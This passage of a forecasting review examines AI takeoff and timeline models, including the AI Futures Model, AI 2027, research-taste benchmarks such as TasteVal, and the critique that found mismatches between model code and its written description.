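Growing computing power and better coding also speed up takeoff in the full model, but the fastest takeoffs usually require a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's settings, this singularity occurred in 38% of runs. In 17%, the acceleration was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model, which had a *b* of about 0.7.

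The AI 2027 model had no separate estimate of how fast taste improves. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, adding one accounts for most of the change from doublings that get shorter to doublings that get longer. A guess about taste therefore did much to slow the takeoff forecast. The choice of β matters as much. If β is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, taste would have to double more than once for every doubling of effective compute. That is about four times as fast as the December settings assume.

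### Measuring taste as saved compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) was the first direct measurement of part of research taste. It tested how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results when someone else has chosen the problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the design of the test, which helps explain why its definition of taste suits their model.

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, divided the work between two AI agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The Researcher can't see the code, and the Coder isn't allowed to give research advice. This largely separates taste from programming skill. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, it performed about as well as when it directed a separate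 Coder.

The eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models, and making them resist adversarial prompts. Their details are secret so that developers can't train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task they did not use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, including 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the nine languages. The Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the pages and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu ones.

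Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford worked under the same conditions and with the same Coder. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

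Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the compute that a researcher saves in reaching a given score. If a model reaches a score in 20 hours and the best expert needs 40, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. If the expert passes the model's final 40-hour score after only 10 hours, the multiplier is 0.25. For models far from the expert level, they compared each one with a reference model closer to its own level and multiplied the ratios together.

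This definition corresponds closely to taste in the AI Futures Model, where doubling taste halves the time needed to reach a given software efficiency with the same chips. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each task. These are some of the results, with final scores on a scale where 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the best expert's:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
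|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary between tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

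The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear acceleration.

Diminishing returns can explain how a slightly better result can come with a much larger compute multiplier. Suppose an expert achieves 90% of the final improvement in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that achieves 90% of that improvement has a compute multiplier of 0.5, and one that achieves all of it has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles although the improvement is only 11% larger. Similarly, Opus 5.5 finished only slightly ahead of Opus 5.0, but its compute multiplier was 1.8 times as large.

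Time saved is the right measure for the AI Futures Model because real AI research also has diminishing returns. But the measured growth depends on how sharply returns diminish on these eight tasks with this budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the budget, the recent doubling time became longer.

Measured taste also depends on how much the model thinks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Making it keep thinking between experiments raised the multiplier by a further 38%, although the uncertainty range includes zero gain. The AI Futures Model assigns one value of taste to each level of effective compute, so a forecaster who fits it to TasteVal has to choose how much thinking to allow.

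In December 2025, Kokotajlo noted that under his default settings the model has AI matching the taste of the median company researcher in May 2030, which he thought "sounds about right". Opus 5.5 beat the best of several experts on TasteVal more than three years before that date. Comparing the two gives a rough check on the model. Either AI's taste is far ahead of the forecast, or TasteVal tests an easier skill than the one in the model.

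### What the tasks leave out

TasteVal may test an easier skill than researchers at an AI company need. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem, and each experiment fits on one chip and usually gets a reliable score within ten minutes. Researchers at an AI company often have to invent their own measure of success, and a large experiment may occupy thousands of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of clean scoring by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that messier tasks would change the doubling time. The experts never attempted the tasks without the scoring method, and their performance might have dropped as much.

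The tasks may also do little to reward invention. An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found no component that was missing from the existing literature, either in those or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components, and 8% modified one. So the lack of inventions may reflect the limits of 40-hour tasks more than those of AI. Progress could still slow down if continuing the trend requires new ideas.

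The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Do other tests measure the same skill?

*TastyBench*, published in December 2025, divides taste into strategic taste ("picking what mountain to climb") and tactical taste (choosing how to climb it). TasteVal covers tactical taste. Other researchers have tried to measure strategic taste, and AI has done much worse on their tests.

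*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most models' results were hard to distinguish from chance.

The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues built the test. At first, their researchers agreed with each other about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped judgements made without strong confidence. It reached 77% when they kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. TASTE therefore measures agreement on the clearest cases, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

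*TastyBench* uses citations instead of opinions. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations, then asks AI models to predict the ranking from summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, no better than some weaker models. *TastyBench* has no human result for comparison, and citations also reflect the researchers' fame and computing power. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

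Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026, using how closely those papers matched each other as the human level. The agents reached 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches.

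Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The proposals that matched no human paper received the worst reviews, which suggests that most were weaker rather than overlooked opportunities. Expert reviews can mislead, though. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's ideas looked better than people's at first, but lost some of that advantage once someone carried them out.

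Newer models did not do better on IdeaTaste. For machine learning systems, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 5.95% on matching ideas, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, scored 2.32% with the same method. The human level was 13.56%. Several of the six models were small and cheap, so the best models might do better. But these results show no growth comparable to that on TasteVal.

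Predicting an experiment's result comes closer to what TasteVal measures, since a researcher who can do that doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their runs, given the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Naively predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Random variation between repeated runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error is about halfway between these two values and has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

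These results are hard to explain with a single skill. Opus 5 beat the expert baseline on TasteVal but was near chance on TASTE. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, with no comparable jump in the ability to predict results. Individual scores on TASTE are uncertain by about ±10 percentage points, which could account for some of the disagreement but doesn't easily explain why the leading models are ahead of experts on one test and 17 points behind on another.

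The main difference between TasteVal and the tests of strategic taste may be feedback. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run on TasteVal, so it could recover from a bad guess within hours. The tests of strategic taste require an AI to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. An AI could be excellent at learning from quick experiments and still choose poorly between projects that take six months.

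Researchers could check whether human taste is a single skill by giving the same people all of these tests. If it is, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Testing a large enough group would also show how much better the top researchers are than the median, which is currently based on guesses in the model. TasteVal has only about three experts per task, which is too few to show this.

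### Putting the measured rate into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their result in the AI Futures Model. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Replacing the 8 with 4.6 had these effects:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
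|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", and the calculation rests on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the recent trend will continue. With a doubling every 8 points, about half of the runs have a taste-only singularity, so a typical run is close to the boundary where *m* equals β. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.6 points, *m* would be about 1.7 times β, and each doubling of taste would take roughly 25% less time than the last. At the rate before December 2025, one doubling every 15.7 points, each doubling of taste would take about twice as long as the last. The recent trend is less than a year old, and its 95% interval, from 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes the 8-point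 value that it replaced.

The calculation also assumes that taste grows as fast in an AI company's research as on tasks with one chip and quick, reliable scores. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that it could grow more slowly or more quickly in company research. Growth may be slower where results are hard to check. It may be faster because companies run many experiments at once, and AI may be getting better at using extra chips even faster than at saving time on one.

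The same rate could also overturn Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, because their estimate leaves out taste. A doubling every 4.6 points would make experiment compute about 15% more effective with each point. If AI ran all research, that would be enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range they consider plausible for the return to better AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

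The weakest assumption is that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the part it does. The poor results on strategic taste give little reason to expect this. Suppose that choosing problems and running experiments contribute equally to taste on a logarithmic scale, and that skill at choosing problems still doubles every 15.7 points, the older rate. Taste as a whole would then double every 7.1 points, only slightly faster than Kokotajlo's original 8 points, so most of the increase from 51% to 88% would disappear.

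## Where model code departs from its written description

Putting a measured rate into a model, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with research taste, works only if the code uses the number as the model's written description implies. Romer asked whether words match symbols and whether symbols match observations. A simulation adds code to the words and symbols. The code produces the forecast date, so where it differs from the description, the code determines what a variable means.

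An accurate description can still be coded in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster writes that the human contribution to AI progress will halve after 2028 because companies can't keep hiring at the same rate. Progress that was running at 3 times the 2024 pace with AI's help then falls to 1.5 times if AI multiplies what people do, or to 2.5 times if AI's contribution is added to theirs. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) took the geometric mean of the two, here 1.9, and said so in *Timelines Forecast*, the written account of the AI 2027 timeline model. The same program contains other choices that they didn't mention or that differed from what they had written.

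Outsiders know this because the forecasters published their code, which is roughly 300 lines long. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal compared the code with the written description.

### A fitted curve that the simulation doesn't use

The method Lifland trusted most starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research engineering tasks. It predicts when AI will "saturate" the benchmark, meaning reach a score of 1.5, about what the best human could achieve on average. It then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder.

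Lifland and Jurkovic describe fitting an S-shaped curve to the record scores, which had reached about 0.6. They set the bottom of the curve at 0 and drew its ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0. The fit puts saturation in 2026. The code contains no such curve. It draws the saturation date from an interval that each forecaster typed in:

| Where the date comes from | 80% interval for saturation |
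|---|---|
| The curve in the text | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland and Jurkovic point out that the first interval covers only uncertainty about the ceiling. The others should therefore be wider. Both forecasters also expected the curve to be slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Jurkovic's interval nevertheless starts and ends earlier than the curve's.

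Titotal accused the forecasters of discarding their calculation, and at first called the write-up a falsehood. Titotal later withdrew that word and apologised, because the typed-in intervals do appear in a table in the RE-Bench section, but still objected that readers would assume the curve fed into the simulation. Lifland agreed that the text should have been clearer, but defended adjusting a fitted result by intuition.

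In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) also disputed that the curve had been thrown out, since the forecasters used it to inform their guesses. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but it changes the variable's grade, because a reader of the text would think the saturation date was extrapolated from data, while the simulation uses the forecasters' judgment.

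The curve also depends on a guessed ceiling. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving on RE-Bench. Lifland replied that nobody should give weight to a ceiling of about 0.5 when METR's reference solutions already score 1.0. He is right, but the ceiling then has to come from something other than the record scores. If it were 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. The forecasters originally wrote that changing the ceiling made little difference to the date, and in December 2025 they added the words "within this range".

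In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch, which supplied its own parameter values, praised the method as "grounded in data" because it uses METR's time horizon trend. FutureSearch's median estimates add up to 75 months of progress, at the 2024 pace, between saturation and a superhuman coder, but time horizon accounts for only 13 of them. It accounts for 18 of 43 months in Lifland's estimates and 16 of 33 in Jurkovic's. Price data informed the estimate of how long it takes to make the AI cheap and fast. The estimates for the remaining months, which cover skills such as working without automatic feedback, are mostly judgement.

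### A speedup that falls below one

The simulation counts progress in months at the 2024 pace. At each step it takes the speedup that AI gives to algorithmic progress, averages it with a constant pace of 1 for computing power, and moves forward by that amount. The speedup *v* rises from its present value, *m*₀, to the value a superhuman coder would give, *m*₁:

$$v = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{p}$$

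Here *p* is the share of the distance already covered, from 0 at the start to 1 at the superhuman coder milestone. Jurkovic's central values are about 1.1 for *m*₀ and 5.5 for *m*₁. The 1.1 reflects Jurkovic's guess that AI tools make algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

Titotal ran the equation backwards by making *p* negative and got a speedup of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. The speedup should have been close to 1, because the tools gave little help that year. Titotal concluded that the model has AI progress running 66% faster than in 2022, far more than Jurkovic's 3–30%. thezvi repeated the 66% figure and judged the objection technically correct.

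Titotal's 66% doesn't follow from 1.1 and 0.6, because 1.1 divided by 0.6 is 1.83, or 83% faster. Probably the 1.1 is the speedup of algorithmic progress, and the 0.6 was read off a graph of overall progress, which includes the constant pace for compute. With Jurkovic's central values, the equation gives an overall pace of 1.05 at the start and 0.64 to 0.70 three years earlier, depending on the time horizon curve. That makes overall progress 49% to 64% faster at the start than three years earlier, close to titotal's figure.

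But Jurkovic's estimate was about algorithmic progress alone. For that, the equation gives a speedup of 0.28 to 0.41 three years earlier, so the speedup has grown by a factor of 2.7 to 3.9. Titotal's arithmetic was wrong, and the objection is stronger than titotal presented it.

The forecasters disclosed the cause in December 2025. They had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, instead of the whole speedup:

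$$v = 1 + (m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{p}$$

The program stored the gains above 1, but it added the 1 back before interpolating instead of afterwards. In the intended equation, a speedup of 1 means no help from AI, and the value can never fall below 1. Running that equation backwards with Jurkovic's numbers gives a speedup of 1.006 for 2022. The present speedup of 1.1 is about 9% higher, which fits the 3–30% range. So titotal's backward run had exposed a symptom of this bug.

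The two equations agree at both ends, so checking the first and last values would not reveal the mistake. They differ in between, as Lifland's central values show:

| Share of the distance covered | Speedup as intended | Speedup as coded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Suppose a superhuman coder is 48 months away at the 2024 pace. With these values, it arrives after 31 months if the model runs as intended, and after 25 months if it runs as coded. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the difference changes their model's median by about 9 months.

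### Misleading labels

The forecasters gave their time horizon curves names such as "exponential" and "superexponential". In the exponential case, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, not every 4.5 calendar months. With Jurkovic's values, the overall pace rises from 1.05 to 3.25 times the 2024 pace on the way to a superhuman coder, so a doubling takes 4.3 calendar months at the start and 1.4 at the end. Choosing the "exponential" case therefore still gives faster-than-exponential growth in calendar time. Lifland agreed that this needed explaining, and the text now specifies that the names apply "before taking into account AI R&D automation".

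Another label doesn't match its number. One milestone in the RE-Bench method is AI that can do software projects that take people "about 1 month". The table of inputs gives the project length as an 80% interval from 8 to 1,000 working hours. The simulation uses a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends, here 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Elsewhere in the text the interval starts at 4 hours, which would make the median 63 hours.

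The most widely seen mismatch was in a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed time horizon curving steeply upwards. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the code used 10%. Other things equal, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months at 15% and after 45 months at 10%. The graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, when METR had measured 15, and left out the two oldest models.

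No version of the timeline model had produced this curve. Lifland told titotal that it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Yet Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario for a general audience, and Kokotajlo both shared versions of the graph with new AI systems added. Kokotajlo described one new point as consistent with AI 2027's prediction but cautioned that it was too early to tell. Such a match can't support the model, nor could tdko's comparison with the same graph refute it.

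After titotal complained about the graph, Lifland plotted actual simulation runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. He accepted that the graph did not represent these runs and apologised. thezvi thought the graph had still served its purpose as a rough illustration, but this is not a fair defence because the caption did not describe it as one.

### Mistakes in the reasoning behind the code

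Sometimes the code does what its modelers intended, but their intention rests on a mistake. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the original model ignored diminishing returns (the β of zero mentioned earlier) because the forecasters had mistakenly treated a speedup as a comparison between two dates rather than between two companies at the same stage of research.

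The text did not contradict the code on this point, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake. Lifland credits Peter Johnson, who raised the problems that led to this correction before titotal's critique appeared.

Lifland corrected the model in May 2025. In the simpler version, which only extends the time horizon trend, the median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Allowing for diminishing returns added 13 months, out of a total of 18. In the RE-Bench version, it added 8 months out of 15. The effects of the separate changes do not add up exactly to the total, but allowing for diminishing returns had the largest effect in both versions.

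The forecasters found another mistake in the step for cost and speed. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that lets a company run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland had estimated how long a 30-fold fall in cost would take, then adjusted for speed. His central estimate was 6.9 months.

The definition requires much more than a 30-fold improvement. If making one agent 30 times as fast is worth 30² = 900 extra agents, as he later assumed, then 30 times as many agents at that speed do 27,000 times the labour. The program correctly used the number it was given, but that number was an estimate of the wrong quantity. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported that correct reasoning would have given 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another.

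By the time the AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 models, Lifland's date for a superhuman coder had moved five years. With every parameter at its median, the old time horizon model gave January 2027, and the new one December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly like this:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years later |
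| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year later |

The disclosed errors all fall in the first row, which includes the correction for diminishing returns and a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. Fixing the interpolation bug accounts for about half of the reduction in that estimate, and the other half came from replacing a method that was too optimistic even without the bug. Errors in the model therefore account for somewhat less than two of the five years. About seven months come from new evidence that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than predicted. Most of the rest comes from revised judgements and a more detailed model.

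### How the forecasters responded

Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, promised corrections, and awarded a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. He also agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon paper.

They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their timeline model was the "least bad" one available. The corrected models of May 2025 still gave a probability of roughly 25–40% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then edited his reply to say that it plausibly would.

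Titotal and the forecasters disagree about what a model is for. Titotal wants equations to have strong theoretical support or a good fit to past data. The forecasters think that leaving out a factor for lack of data is worse than guessing its size. Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points but was too dismissive of this kind of work.

A forecast can defensibly include guesses, but readers need to know which numbers are guesses. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning, partly because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

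### Corrections to the successor model

The AI Futures Model has a longer written explanation than its predecessor, with an interactive diagram. It also has many more equations, and one early reader couldn't find them all in one place. Kwa talked with two of the modellers for about an hour before writing his summary, but it still describes the slope of research taste in units that cannot be right, as the previous section explained.

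The first corrections came within ten days. On 8 January 2026, the modellers fixed an issue in their comparison with AI 2027. The fix moved the new model's date for a superhuman coder slightly later and made its takeoff slightly slower.

A reader found a subtler discrepancy by changing the setting for how much easier each doubling of time horizon gets. The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was 2.7 years at a setting of 0.90 and over 4 years at 1.00. According to the description, though, time horizon only helps to set the capability at which an Automated Coder arrives, and isn't directly relevant to what follows.

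One of the modellers investigated by comparing two ways of delaying the Automated Coder. Raising that setting to 0.99 put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead put them in December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four years and two months in both cases. The modeller concluded that a later start makes takeoff slower, mainly because computing power is growing more slowly by then. A later requirement also flattens the curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do. The description is literally correct, since time horizon affects takeoff only indirectly, but someone who read it and left this setting unchanged while studying takeoff would have missed a large effect.

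In August 2026, the AI Futures Project replaced an approximation that had counted some of AI's help twice. To estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the model compares growth in time horizon with growth in effective compute. The old version used the effective compute growth that people would have achieved without AI, although AI was already contributing to the time horizon trend.

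Suppose effective compute would grow tenfold a year without AI but grows 12.6-fold with AI's help, while time horizon doubles three times a year. At that pace, nine more doublings take three years, during which effective compute grows 2,000-fold. The old calculation would require only 1,000-fold growth, the amount expected from three years of progress without AI. It would then apply the faster growth rate, so the milestone would arrive after 2.7 years instead of three. The error was harmless when AI gave almost no help, but it grew as AI became more useful.

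The same update made the program simulate the training run for each new model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. A company has to train a new model before a better algorithm can improve its best AI, but multiplying training compute by software efficiency implies that the improvement is immediate.

### What the predicted date refers to

The milestone has more than one definition. The August 2026 definition, given earlier, depends on whether the leading company would rather lose its human engineers or its coding AI. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead defines the milestone by productivity. An AI reaches it if, brought back to the present day and given 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much done alone as the human coders would without AI.

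Both versions compare AI without people to people without AI, but they can give different dates. A company's preference depends on wages, law, reputation and what it expects to need next year, as well as on output, while the footnote counts only productivity, over a fixed period and with a fixed computing budget. Researchers could learn about the preference by asking managers, but to test the productivity version they would need to run a coding department with no people in it.

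Both definitions are weaker than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests, because human coders can still be useful when an AI meets them. Suppose a company's coders produce 100 units of work without AI, the AI produces 100 without coders, and together they produce 300. This AI qualifies, but firing the coders would cut the company's output by two thirds. Lifland also told AXRP that people would still be useful after the milestone.

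In the simulation, AI effectively has to be able to do every coding task to reach the milestone, although neither definition requires this. The program combines labour on different coding tasks with the CES formula given earlier, in which ρ is −2. If AI can't do some share of the tasks, however small, and nobody else does them, the formula gives a total output of zero. An AI that does 99% of coding tasks very well therefore produces nothing on its own and can't match the human coders. A real company might manage without the last 1%, or find a way round it.

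Comparing forecasts from different years is even harder, because the AI 2027 models predicted the superhuman coder, a much more demanding milestone. Its definition is also easy to misread. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, first thought it meant an AI that needs 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers to match ordinary engineers, which would be weaker than an Automated Coder. Lifland explained that the AI has to match a workforce with 30 copies of every engineer, each working 30 times as fast.

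The forecasters also did not settle what their dates assume about policy until August 2026, when they decided that all their dates describe what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. *Timelines Forecast* had opened by assuming no slowdown by governments or companies, but its overall "all-things-considered" forecast also took account of geopolitics. Supporting material for the successor model implied that the forecasters had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they had thought little about them, and some had assumed there would be none.

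The two readings can differ a lot. If an Automated Coder has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. Anyone who later checks the forecast needs to know which number the forecaster meant. If governments intervene, the 50% forecast, which assumes no slowdown, can't be scored.

### Checking the older models

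Readers can check other models in the same way. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with a mathematical description for readers with a background in economics or mathematics. The code is public, so readers can compare each equation with the line of code that implements it, and Epoch AI invites them to report problems in the repository.

The retrospectives on biological anchors instead compared Cotra's inputs with what happened later. Even if every input had proved accurate, that would not show that the calculation combined them as described. An error in the calculation could also go unnoticed if it offset a wrong input.

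There are two published figures for the automation gap in *GATE*, 0.55 and 0.52, and only the code can show which one the simulation uses. With the default requirement, automation starts at about half as much effective compute with 0.55 as with 0.52. The mismatch between 2020 and 2025 units is a bigger problem. If the code doesn't convert between them, its requirement is a different quantity from the one Cotra estimated, even though it has the same name and nearly the same value.

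## How much the forecasts depend on unmeasured variables

An unmeasurable variable matters little if changing it hardly affects the forecast. For example, nobody can yet measure the coding uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, but changing it barely moves the forecast arrival date. How much easier each doubling of time horizon gets is just as hard to measure, and changing it can move that date from 2028 to 2049.

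Forecasters can find out how much a variable matters by changing its value, or by building a model that does without it.

### A model without time horizon or research taste

In February 2026, Kwa built METR's eight-parameter model in about 15 hours. The model has two main equations and leaves out time horizon and research taste.

In the Jones equation, research labour and computing power improve software while ideas get harder to find. AI adds to the labour by taking over tasks, as in Amdahl's law. In the other equation, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, which is a deliberately cautious choice.

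The median date for AI doing 99% of AI research is late 2032, although another passage of the same note has mid-2032. These are the inputs, with the grades used in this report:

| Input | Value | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower | Observed so far, a forecast after that |
| Growth of research staff | Twofold a year until 2029, then 10% | Observed so far, a forecast after that |
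| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | Convention-dependent |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 | Convention-dependent |
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Judged |
| Growth in effective compute that takes the share from 50% to 73% | 4.5- to 67-fold | Judged |
| Labour's share of the returns to labour and compute | 0.12 to 0.35 | Judged |
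| Combined returns to labour and compute | 0.8 to 1 | Judged |

METR calls all the listed inputs "educated guesses", though the growth of chips and staff to date is better established than the rest. Nobody has counted how many research tasks are automated. Under Amdahl's law, the share of tasks automated is equivalent to how much AI multiplies research labour, so measuring it involves all the problems of measuring uplift.

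METR found that two parameters delay the milestone most: β and the growth in effective compute needed to automate more tasks. Even so, a β of 0.9 gives a median date of 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

A rough calculation shows how unequal the inputs are. Suppose that effective compute keeps growing at its starting pace, 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, that AI already does 37.5% of tasks, and that going from 50% to 73% takes a 17-fold increase. AI then reaches 99% after 5.7 years. Changing one input at a time gives:

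| Input changed | Values | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that takes the share from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold or 67-fold | 3.0 or 8.4 |
| Share of tasks already automated | 50% or 25% | 5.1 or 6.3 |
| Yearly growth of software efficiency | 10-fold or 3-fold | 4.5 or 7.1 |

So the guess about how much AI can do today matters fairly little, while the guess about how quickly automation spreads matters a lot.

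METR gives only one value for the growth of software efficiency, 5-fold, although it names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties. A sensitivity analysis reflects only the uncertainty that forecasters put into it, so if they fix a parameter or guess too narrow a range for it, the forecast will seem to depend little on that parameter.

### What survives the simplification

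METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". This is right in the limited sense that a model without superexponential time horizons or the numbers for research taste still produces a date in the early 2030s. Rejecting both is therefore not enough to refute such a date.

But the two models are not independent. Both use the Jones equation and an S-shaped automation curve, and Kwa took parameter values partly from other timeline models. The simpler model's projection of computing power after 2030 also approximates the AI Futures Model's. If automation stalled at 80% because the remaining tasks required something that more effective compute doesn't provide, both models would be wrong for the same reason.

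A timeline model may be able to leave out research taste, but a takeoff model needs it to forecast how fast AI improves after it has automated research. The simpler model therefore can't produce that forecast, which is one of the AI Futures Model's main results and changed a lot when TasteVal's rate for taste replaced Kokotajlo's.

### Kwa and Lifland on uplift

Kwa dropped time horizon partly because he thought even rough estimates of uplift would give "much tighter confidence intervals". Lifland doubted this, and the two discussed it after the note appeared.

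When Kwa wrote, the AI Futures Project's website gave an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which in the simpler model means that AI does 37.5% of tasks. Kwa argued that if AI did at most 20% a year earlier, the automation curve must be fairly steep, and forecasters should give less weight to dates as late as 2049. If AI continued along the same curve at the same pace, it would do 95% of tasks in about four years.

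Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. He also said that the website was out of date and should have shown 1.8 instead of 1.6. That correction reduces the four years to 2.7. If AI did 10% of tasks at the start of 2025 instead of 20%, the four years fall to two even without the correction. Those shares correspond to uplifts of 1.11 and 1.25, and no study from early 2025 was precise enough to tell them apart at an AI company.

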